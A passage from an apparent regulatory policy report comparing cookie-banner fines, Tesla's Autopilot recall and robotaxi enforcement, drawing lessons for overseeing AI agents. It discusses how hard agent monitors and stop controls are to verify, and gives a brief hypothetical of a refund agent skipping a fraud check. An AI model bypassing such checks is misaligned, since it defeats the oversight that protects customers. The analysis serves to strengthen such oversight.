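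A daily penalty takes away some of the profit a company makes by continuing a violation after it has been fined. A penalty of €100,000 a day comes to €36.5 million a year, or roughly 6% of Alphabet's estimated profit from France. If giving users an easy way to refuse cookies would have cost Google more than this, paying the penalty would have been cheaper, and French law does not allow a higher daily rate. The prospect of another fine, of up to 2% of worldwide turnover, in a case that the CNIL could easily prove, was more likely to deter Google.

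The CNIL would not explain how it had calculated the fine. It cited warnings in European case law that companies could compare predictable fines with the profits from breaking the law. Becker's model assumes that every offender makes this comparison.

The CNIL regularly uses daily penalties and adjusts them to a company's finances. Its notices *Closure of the injunction issued against MICROSOFT IRELAND OPERATIONS LIMITED* (2023) and *Mobile games* describe orders against Microsoft, over its search engine Bing, and against the games publisher Voodoo.

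| Company and subject | Order issued | Fine | Penalty per day of delay | Order closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, information about cookies | December 2020 | €100m | €100,000 | April 2021 |
| Google, refusal button | December 2021 | €150m | €100,000 | July 2023 |
| Facebook, refusal button | December 2021 | €60m | €100,000 | July 2022 |
| Microsoft, consent on Bing | December 2022 | €60m | €60,000 | May 2023 |
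| Voodoo, advertising identifier | December 2022 | €3m | €20,000 | July 2023 |

A company under such an order must send proof of compliance before the deadline. If the order concerns a cookie banner, the CNIL can check that proof by opening the website. The FTC, by contrast, needed a new investigation to penalise Facebook under its 2012 order, and the process took until 2019.

### What Google and Facebook changed

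Google asked for six months to comply, arguing that the work was complex, and got three. On 21 April 2022, *New cookie choices in Europe* (Adhya, 2022), written by a Google product manager, announced a banner with equal "Reject all" and "Accept all" buttons. The banner had begun appearing on YouTube in France earlier that month, at about the time the deadline expired. Google planned to extend it to Search and to the rest of the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, although the order covered only users in France. Adhya wrote that Google had re-engineered the way cookies work on its sites, and credited "specific direction" from the CNIL. Companies seldom name a regulator as the reason for a redesign. Because Google did, the cause is clearer here than for most of Facebook's changes under the FTC.

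Facebook added a button labelled "Only allow essential cookies" above the button for accepting all cookies. The consultancy Aphaia reports that the CNIL closed the case on 11 July 2022 after finding that Facebook had made the change in time. Google's case stayed open for another year. GRC Report's *Closing of Injunction Against Google LLC and GOOGLE IRELAND LIMITED* notes that closing the case did not certify that Google's new banner complied with the law.

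### Whether other websites followed

The most detailed evidence comes from *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 European countries from 25 points between 2018 and 2024, and used software to find the banners and classify their buttons. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share with both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. Both percentages are probably underestimates, since the software found only about half of the banners that the researchers found by hand.

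In France, the researchers found 16% more compliant sites in March 2022, just after the fines, and a further 22% by September, after Google announced its new banner. They saw no similar rise after the CNIL published its recommendation or when the period for adapting ended. This suggests that the fines increased compliance in a way that advice had not.

However, the French sample has only 81 sites, so each rise probably reflects changes at fewer than 20 sites. One of the researchers also works at the CNIL. The CNIL gave a different account of the timing in its decision against Google, where it wrote that hundreds of thousands of sites had already added a way to refuse. If so, the recommendation and its deadline had more effect than the 81-site sample suggests.

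Comparing countries doesn't settle whether enforcement led sites to add a reject option. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of sites with one correlated more strongly with whether a regulator had published guidance (*r* = 0.62) than with its number of cookie cases (*r* = 0.42). Denmark had the highest share in 2024, at 61%, with 15 cases and no recorded fines. Slovakia, with no recorded cases or guidance, reached 43%, about the same as Spain, which had 74 cases. General attitudes to privacy could explain part of this, as could changes firms made across Europe because of one country's regulator.

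A credible threat can be enough to make companies comply if the violation is obvious. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb contacted the owners of 500 websites that used cookie banners from the supplier OneTrust, before filing formal complaints. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems. This campaign makes it harder to credit the CNIL with all of the later improvement.

OneTrust and similar suppliers could have changed the default banner for thousands of customers at once. Dimova and colleagues expected the suppliers to do this after the fines, but found little response from them. In 2024, 55% of the sites using the supplier Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 13% of those using Cookies Consent. Most of the improvement apparently came from website owners changing their own settings. The owners were comparable to AI deployers and the suppliers to AI labs, so this is a case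 in which fines had little effect on the suppliers.

In August 2022, one supplier added a "Reject All" button for users covered by the GDPR but kept its old banner in other countries, according to *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024).

Reject buttons also spread in other samples. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) followed 2,400 domains in Europe, North America and elsewhere for nine months. It reports a rise of 9.3 percentage points in "Reject all" buttons after enforcement, with no sign of an earlier trend. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) found accept and reject buttons on the first page at 60.6% of EU websites in data from 2024, and attributes the growth since 2018 largely to the CNIL's fines. The share was higher outside the EU, at 68.5%, so the French fines are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

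### Whether refusing stops the tracking

All these studies counted buttons. Nobody seems to have measured tracking on the same sites before and after the fines, so the evidence on whether refusing cookies stops the tracking comes mainly from individual inspections.

When the CNIL inspected the online fashion retailer Shein's site in August 2023, the site placed new cookies and continued to read old ones even after users clicked "Reject all". It had also placed advertising cookies before visitors made any choice. The CNIL fined Shein €150 million in September 2025 (CNIL, *Cookies placed without consent*, 2025). The fine was about 2% of the revenue that Shein's Irish company reported for Europe in 2023, according to National Technology News' *Data protection in spotlight as Shein fined €150m for cookie misuse*. Shein said it would appeal. It had changed its site during the proceedings, so the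 CNIL saw no need to order changes.

In November 2024 the CNIL fined the telecoms company Orange €50 million for continuing to read cookies after users of its website withdrew their consent, and for placing advertisements among users' emails. It closed the accompanying order ten months later. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the fine in October 2026. The ruling rests on the principle that a site must stop reading cookies when a user withdraws consent, even if nobody uses the data afterwards (Musset, 2026, *Publicités et cookies*). This makes the rule much easier to enforce, because an inspector can watch a browser send a cookie but would have to search Orange's servers to find out whether anyone had used it.

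With Google's new banner, people who created a Google account still found it harder to refuse cookies for personalised advertising than to accept them. Google corrected this only in October 2023, 18 months after introducing the banner and three months after the CNIL closed the case about it. The order had named google.fr and youtube.com, and Google apparently did not make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them everywhere else.

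In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google €325 million over the account pages and over advertisements placed among Gmail users' emails. *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025) reports that the cookie violation affected more than 74 million accounts. The CNIL called Google negligent because it had already fined the company twice over cookies. The new order gave Google six months to make the changes, after which two Google companies would each owe €100,000 per day of delay.

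Some sites comply in ways that leave users with little real choice. *Thou Shalt Not Reject* (2023) examines banners that offer a paid subscription instead of a reject button, as on the German news site Spiegel. Banner design also affects what people choose. Only 20% of users clicked "Reject All" in the data from the supplier that added it. The supplier later gave the button the same colour as the accept button and added an "X" that also counted as a refusal, and refusals rose above 70%. Many of the sites that Dimova and colleagues counted as compliant may therefore still steer most visitors towards accepting.

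### What an outsider can check

Some of these violations were easier to see than others. An inspector can spot a missing button by looking at the page, but needs a browser tool that lists cookies to find the ones Shein placed after a user refused them. In a case against the retailer Fnac, the CNIL had to examine the data leaving a mobile app. *Cookies and mobile application* describes requests that sent a user's identifier and the products viewed to another company's domain without consent. The CNIL inspected the app in March 2024 and fined Fnac €7 million on 22 October 2026. The case took 31 months, compared with seven for Google's banner, though the difficulty of the inspection is probably only one reason for the difference.

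The CNIL has made simple violations even easier to punish. Since 2022, one member of its sanctions committee can decide a straightforward case alone, with a maximum fine of €20,000. The CNIL issued 38 such penalties between June and October 2026, some of them over cookies. In July 2026, the Conseil d'État approved a model banner that the CNIL had proposed, according to Musset (2026), in *Vie privée sur Internet*. An inspector can now compare a site's banner with an approved example.

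Some safeguards for AI agents are as easy to see as a cookie consent button, and others are hidden inside the company. The table shows which are which for the refund agent from the first section.

| Safeguard | What an outsider can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the customer is dealing with an AI | Start a conversation and look for it | Very little |
| Stop control | Press it in the middle of a task | Whether the agent continues on the company's servers |
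| $100 limit on refunds | Ask for $150 | Whether another request would get past the limit |
| Monitoring of the agent's actions | Almost nothing | Whether the monitor runs and anyone responds to it |
| Limits on which internal systems the agent can reach | Almost nothing | The permissions themselves |

An authority could order a company to add a notice or a stop control by a deadline or face a daily penalty, much as the CNIL ordered a reject button. For a stop control, the authority would have to check that the agent actually stops, as well as that the button exists. A tester could give the agent a task involving accounts that the tester owns, press stop halfway through and see whether any more payments or messages arrive. This is harder than checking a banner, which normally requires the same number of clicks every time, because an agent may stop in nine trials and carry on in the tenth.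 The tester therefore has to repeat the test.

Monitoring is harder to check because outsiders usually can't see it until it fails. To enforce a duty to monitor, an authority would need the company's logs, or permission to stage a failure and time the response. Otherwise it would have to rely on documents, as the FTC did with Facebook. If authorities prefer cases they can prove, companies may build stop buttons sooner than monitors, even where monitors would prevent more harm.

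## Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers watching the road. The remedy was a software update that made Autopilot's driver monitoring stricter. Monitors are among the hardest safeguards for outsiders to check, but the American vehicle regulator was better placed than most because it has its own test centre and can demand a carmaker's data. In April 2024 it opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, and it does not appear to have published a conclusion.

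### How a recall works

American carmakers can sell a new model without a regulator's approval. They certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check afterwards. NHTSA described this system in September 2026, when it began investigating whether Tesla had correctly certified its driverless Cybercab.

A car can meet every standard and still have a dangerous defect. NHTSA looks for defects in two stages. In a preliminary evaluation, its staff collect crash reports and question the maker. If they still suspect a defect, they begin an engineering analysis and may test the vehicle themselves. If they find a safety defect and the maker does not issue a recall, a panel considers whether NHTSA needs to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

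The maker usually gives way before that point. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes how this happened with Autopilot. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles, and moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Starting in October 2023, it met with Tesla several times to discuss its tentative conclusions and its expectation of a voluntary recall. Tesla decided on the recall on 5 December, the day after the last meeting, to resolve the investigation "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Its position was much like that of a company signing a consent order.

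The maker also describes the defect and designs the remedy, which it must provide free of charge. It then reports every quarter how many vehicles have received the remedy. NHTSA's main check on the remedy is a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy is adequate.

### What investigators found in the crashes

Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must supervise it constantly and be ready to take over. To enforce this, the car checks for hands on the steering wheel and, in some models, monitors the driver with a cabin camera.

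NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency's summary closing the investigation, sets aside 489 of them for reasons such as missing data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Another 145 cars slid off wet or otherwise slippery roads. In the other 111, the driver had unintentionally switched off Autosteer, often without noticing, while the cruise control kept the car moving.

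The timing of the frontal crashes is the best evidence that drivers were not watching. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 crashes for which investigators could work out when the hazard came into view. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for more than ten seconds in 19. A car at 60 mph travels about 130 metres in five seconds. In 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked only in the last second or not at all. All 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA linked to Autopilot misuse were frontal, and 14 people died in them.

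At an earlier stage of the investigation, The Drive reported on 11 crashes in which the cars had registered hands on the wheel, as Tesla's monitoring required, yet no driver took evasive action in the last two to five seconds before the crash. Nine of the cars gave no alert until the final minute, and four gave none at all. Hands on the wheel turned out to be a poor guide to whether drivers were paying attention.

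NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with such a capable system. If a driver nudged the wheel, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, which could discourage drivers from steering. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed on their own. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" worsened the problem by suggesting that the driver was not in control.

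NHTSA's investigators could not determine how often cars on Autopilot crash per mile. Tesla mostly receives crash data only when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. The investigators therefore relied on evidence of how the crashes happened. That evidence is enough to show that driver monitoring failed in many cases, but not that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

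In its recall report, Tesla described the defect as controls whose "prominence and scope" may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse. Tesla had always told drivers to pay attention, but NHTSA's position was that a warning is not enough and that a carmaker has to design for misuse it can foresee.

### What the update changed

Tesla began installing the new software in cars on the production line on 7 December 2023 and planned to start sending it to customers' cars around 12 December, the day it filed the recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy.

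| Problem | What the update did | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that Autosteer is off | Added a setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already sold, and drivers can reverse it |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Made attention checks stricter near traffic controls such as stop signs | Drivers can still use Autopilot there |
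| Drivers stop watching as soon as Autopilot starts | Increased monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later altered its sensitivity |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore the road | Suspended Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera | Works only if the monitor notices |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Enlarged the text and moved it higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

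All five changes affect the car while somebody is driving it, so Tesla did more than paperwork. The suspension is the strongest change, because it takes the product away from a driver who misuses it. The second change is weaker than it might have been, because Tesla could have blocked Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, where its own report says Autosteer is intended to be used.

Tesla sent the recall update remotely, so it reached most cars very quickly. By the first quarterly report, 1.82 million of the 2.03 million cars (90%) had the update, and by January 2026 the share was 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The reports count a car as fixed once it has the software, even if its owner has never turned on the optional setting. They therefore show how quickly Tesla can change its cars but not whether drivers became more attentive.

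### The inquiry into the remedy

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons. The agency already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update: nine frontal crashes, six on slippery roads and five after an accidental override. In tests with the cabin camera covered, its test centre also found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software.

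Tesla had meanwhile released two other updates, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall and wanted to know why Tesla had left the fixes out of it. It also asked how Tesla had tested each part of the remedy on human drivers, and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each part would prevent. Tesla was laying off about a tenth of its workforce at the time. Michigan Public (2024) reported that NHTSA asked for a list of every job at Tesla that involved evaluating human behaviour, and whether those jobs still existed.

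Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with". He thought other carmakers would do the same unless NHTSA responded forcefully. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suggested that NHTSA was reacting to legislators who had accused it of doing too little about automated vehicles.

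Crashes were counted at a lower monthly rate after the recall, so the 20 crashes do not show that the update failed. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types between August 2022 and the end of August 2023, or 17 to 18 a month. The 20 crashes occurred in the four and a half months after the recall, or four to five a month. This rough comparison makes the update look better than it should, because many cars did not have it for the whole period and some crash reports had probably not yet arrived. The separate update for wet roads may also have helped. A proper comparison would use crashes per mile, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the recall update.

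Tesla had until July 2024 to reply, and NHTSA later extended the deadline for part of one answer to 4 September. More than two years on, there is no sign that the inquiry has concluded or led to a second Autopilot recall. Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA has since closed a separate investigation of about 2.6 million Teslas over a feature for moving them remotely, after finding that incidents had occurred only at low speeds.

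Some Tesla drivers still appear to be inattentive. In September 2026 a member of Congress, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the transportation secretary about 43 videos, 17 of them from that year, that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked, which NHTSA's test centre had begun to do in 2024. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings that list three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) was reported as engaged. Parts of those filings are redacted, so outsiders can learn little about whether the monitoring worked.

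The inquiry may also be losing its relevance, because any finding that the Autopilot remedy was inadequate would concern a product that new customers in the US can no longer buy. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January 2026 and steered buyers towards FSD, which costs $99 a month. FSD also needs a supervising driver, but NHTSA excluded it from its 2024 questions. The agency is investigating FSD separately, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) says that one of those investigations will examine whether the system gives drivers adequate warnings.

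### The Florida verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to USA Today's *Tesla loses bid to overturn $243 million Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

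In August 2025 a federal jury found the driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed the next month. Tesla (2026) told investors that it had set aside an "immaterial" sum for the case. The $243 million Tesla would pay in total is about one day's revenue, based on its revenue of $22.39 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

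No change in Tesla's software or marketing can be traced to the verdict. The recall had come 20 months earlier, and the damages did not require Tesla to change anything. But the verdict seems to have changed how Tesla handles lawsuits, since Electrek reports that the company settled at least four more Autopilot cases instead of facing another jury.

More verdicts like this one could change Tesla's safety practice. Electrek puts the number of fatal crashes involving Autopilot or FSD at roughly 50 to 60. If each cost Tesla $243 million, the total would be $12 billion to $15 billion, enough to pay for a lot of engineering. But Tesla will not lose every case, and settling cases one at a time makes the total cost far less visible.

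### The California naming case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla over its product names. Tesla's lawyer argued that the company had "clearly and consistently" told customers that the cars needed supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). An administrative judge disagreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state.

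On 16 December 2025 the DMV accepted the judge's findings. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot to avoid an interruption in sales. In February 2026 California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* confirmed that Tesla had complied.

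The case changed Tesla's marketing within two months of the decision, without a fine. It may also have influenced Tesla's choice to drop Autopilot as a separate product, although Tesla had a commercial reason to move customers to a monthly subscription. There is no evidence that the case changed how the software monitors drivers.

The DMV succeeded partly because it asked for one specific change by a fixed date, much as the CNIL did with cookie banners, and could stop Tesla's sales if the company refused. Private plaintiffs had asked for more in March 2023, when they sought a federal court order making Tesla stop using the FSD name and deactivate the feature. The court turned them down that September.

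### From drivers to people who supervise agents

Driver monitoring is an unusual runtime safeguard because it acts on the person supervising the machine, to keep them ready to step in when the machine fails. Many AI agents also rely on human supervision. In the refund example, the shop might require an employee to approve each payment before the agent sends it. If the agent prepares 400 refunds a day and nearly all of them are correct, the employee will probably start approving them without reading them. An inspector would still find a human approval beside every payment, just as Tesla's cars registered hands on the wheel.

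Carmakers have a commercial reason to keep checks on driver attention light, because people buy automation to do less and each alert reduces that benefit. Claims Journal notes that many Tesla drivers say they can keep their hands off the wheel for long periods, and that some have posted videos suggesting they can do other things while driving. This does not prove that Tesla kept its monitoring weak to sell cars. Other carmakers had the same incentive and, according to NHTSA, matched their monitoring better to what their systems could do. A lab selling a labour-saving agent has a similar incentive not to interrupt its users.

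The recall suggests that a regulator should ask for evidence that supervisors are paying attention, not just that they are present. The shop could occasionally add false claims to the queue and suspend automatic processing for an employee who keeps approving them, similar to Tesla's one-week suspension.

The parallel with AI agents is weakest on who can fix the problem. Tesla designed Autopilot, sold the cars and could update nearly all of them within months, so NHTSA had to deal with only one company. A shop that rents a model from a lab can add an approval step but cannot retrain the model. A lab can update a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that customers have downloaded. NHTSA also works under a vehicle law that gives it crash reports and the power to force a recall. An authority investigating the refund agent might have neither, and a wrongly paid refund is much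 easier to overlook than a crash.

Drivers also have far more reason to pay attention than most people who supervise software, because they may die if they don't. Many stopped watching anyway, which suggests that office workers asked to approve an agent's actions may stop checking them too. Agents can also be harder to supervise than a car, since a driver has only one road to watch. When an agent takes hundreds of actions a minute, or works alongside dozens of others, even an attentive supervisor can't keep up. A stricter attention check would then achieve little, and limiting what the agent can do would protect people better.

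## Cruise and Waymo robotaxis

A robotaxi carries passengers without a human driver, so its operator is in much the same position as a company that deploys AI agents. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), lost its California permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and it never ran driverless cars there again. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has kept operating through a series of software recalls. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

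### The San Francisco collision

That August, days after a state commission allowed Cruise to offer paid rides around the clock, its cars froze at intersections, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the state DMV's only options at the time were to suspend or revoke a permit. The DMV did not want to go that far, so it got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

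On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the prosecutors' account in Local News Matters (2024), the car ran over her and stopped, but did not detect her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres). The car's software caused the dragging, though not the first impact.

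Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA within a day and again after ten days. Products Liability Law Reporter notes that neither report mentioned the dragging, which Cruise disclosed the following month. The company also faced claims that it had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging began.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. On 7 November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. The recall updated their software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA had begun investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and it closed that investigation because of the recall.

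### What the fines punished

Three authorities later penalised Cruise, all for what it had told officials or left out.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Incomplete information about the collision | None of note |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5m | Incomplete crash reports | A plan to improve reporting, regular reports on operations, quarterly meetings |
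| Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation | Annual reports and cooperation under a three-year agreement |

The NHTSA settlement was a consent order, and Fortune (2024) and Insurance Journal (2024) describe its terms. The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors put off prosecuting the company as long as it meets the agreement's terms (Claims Journal, 2024).

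These duties matter for safety because NHTSA relies heavily on companies' crash reports to find defects. Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them. The duties would still count as paperwork compliance, because none of them restricts what a car does on the road.

Cruise's penalties came to $2.1 million, or about $2,200 per car. The authorities could have imposed larger ones. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA warned that failing to answer its questions could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a total of about $139 million. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion and accept an independent monitor after admitting it had misled customers and its regulator about cars that accelerated unintentionally. But Toyota had sold millions of cars, and Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian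 crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that officials gave Cruise credit for investigating itself promptly and offering to cooperate.

### What losing the permits cost

Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension. In December 2023 the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. In late 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, which it expected would save more than $1 billion a year. The three fines together were less than one day of those savings. GM kept some of the technology for Super Cruise, the driver-assistance system in its ordinary cars.

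The fines cannot explain the recall or the departures, because both came before Cruise had paid anything. The suspension is a much more likely cause, but Cruise was under other pressure too. NHTSA was already investigating, and Cruise's engineers had reason to fix the car without a regulator's order once they learned it had dragged somebody. Cruise had also lost money for years, and GM gave the cost of expansion and growing competition as reasons for leaving the robotaxi business. I don't think any single cause is enough, but the suspension probably turned an expensive project into one that GM no longer wanted to defend.

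The suspension incapacitated Cruise in Polinsky and Shavell's sense while it lasted, but it did not produce a safer robotaxi service in California. The DMV's only other suspension of this kind ended similarly. Pony.ai lost its permit after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. The company corrected the faulty code immediately and regained a permit that required a safety driver in the car, then lost it over problems with its test drivers. The DMV reinstated the permit again, but Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a company may leave after a suspension even when it has fixed the fault.

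The threat of losing a permit can also encourage a company to hide a crash. Suppose a permit is worth $1 billion and honestly reporting a bad crash carries a 10% chance of losing it. Reporting then costs the company $100 million on average, so a $2 million fine for concealment is far too small to deter it from hiding the crash. If there is a 50% chance that the concealment is discovered, and the company always loses its permit when it is, hiding the crash costs $500 million on average and reporting is cheaper. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that fines like Cruise's would do little to deter concealment unless companies also expect to lose their permits for it.

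### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has issued several recalls since 2025, including the following.

| Announced | Problem | Cars | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Collisions with gates and chains | 1,212 | Software |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software |
| May 2026 | Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, as an interim remedy |
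| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, route planning and remote help |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes; not staying stopped for police directing traffic | 4,488 | Software for the police signals; still working on the freeway remedy |

The school bus recall has the longest follow-up record. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been other incidents.

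Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A car that had stopped for a bus could now determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Similarly, if the shop from the first section has told its refund agent not to keep customers waiting, a new version of the model might start to treat a fraud check as a delay and skip it.

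Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo planned to file a recall for the fix, and whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district wanted (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 2 December. Every car already had the new software by then, so the recall changed nothing on the road, but it put the fix on the public record and let NHTSA reopen the matter if the fix failed. The investigation may have made the engineers work faster, although Waymo credits its own analysis of a rising number of incidents.

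Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials pointed to at least three violations after 17 November. The district was well placed to notice them because it had already documented 19 incidents and some of its buses carry cameras that record passing cars.

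One of the later violations had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo in Austin that correctly stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus, which lends some support to Waymo's comparison with people.

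In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into the school bus update, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished the update. The update may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. Waymo had distributed the faulty release widely only in mid-September 2025, about two months before it completed the fix. If there had been 20 violations in those two months and 30 in the next eight months of school, most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which would allow a proper comparison.

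Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police do not cite every violation. NHTSA's opening of the query does not mean it has found that the remedy failed.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problems are stronger evidence that a software fix may not last. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, updated the software in June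 and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The new software was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. Even so, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes. Wilkins, citing the recall notice, reports that a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed for construction.

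The DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, effective 11 November. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and also cited one that had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol operation to slow traffic (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone incident, but it took its driverless cars off freeways in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Eight days after the ban took effect, Waymo filed the two November recalls. It was still working on the remedy for closed lanes (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

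In April and May, Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready to go back. This time it has to convince the DMV that they can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It is too early to say whether this will produce a better fix, but Waymo now loses freeway business in its home state until it has one.

### Restricting part of a service

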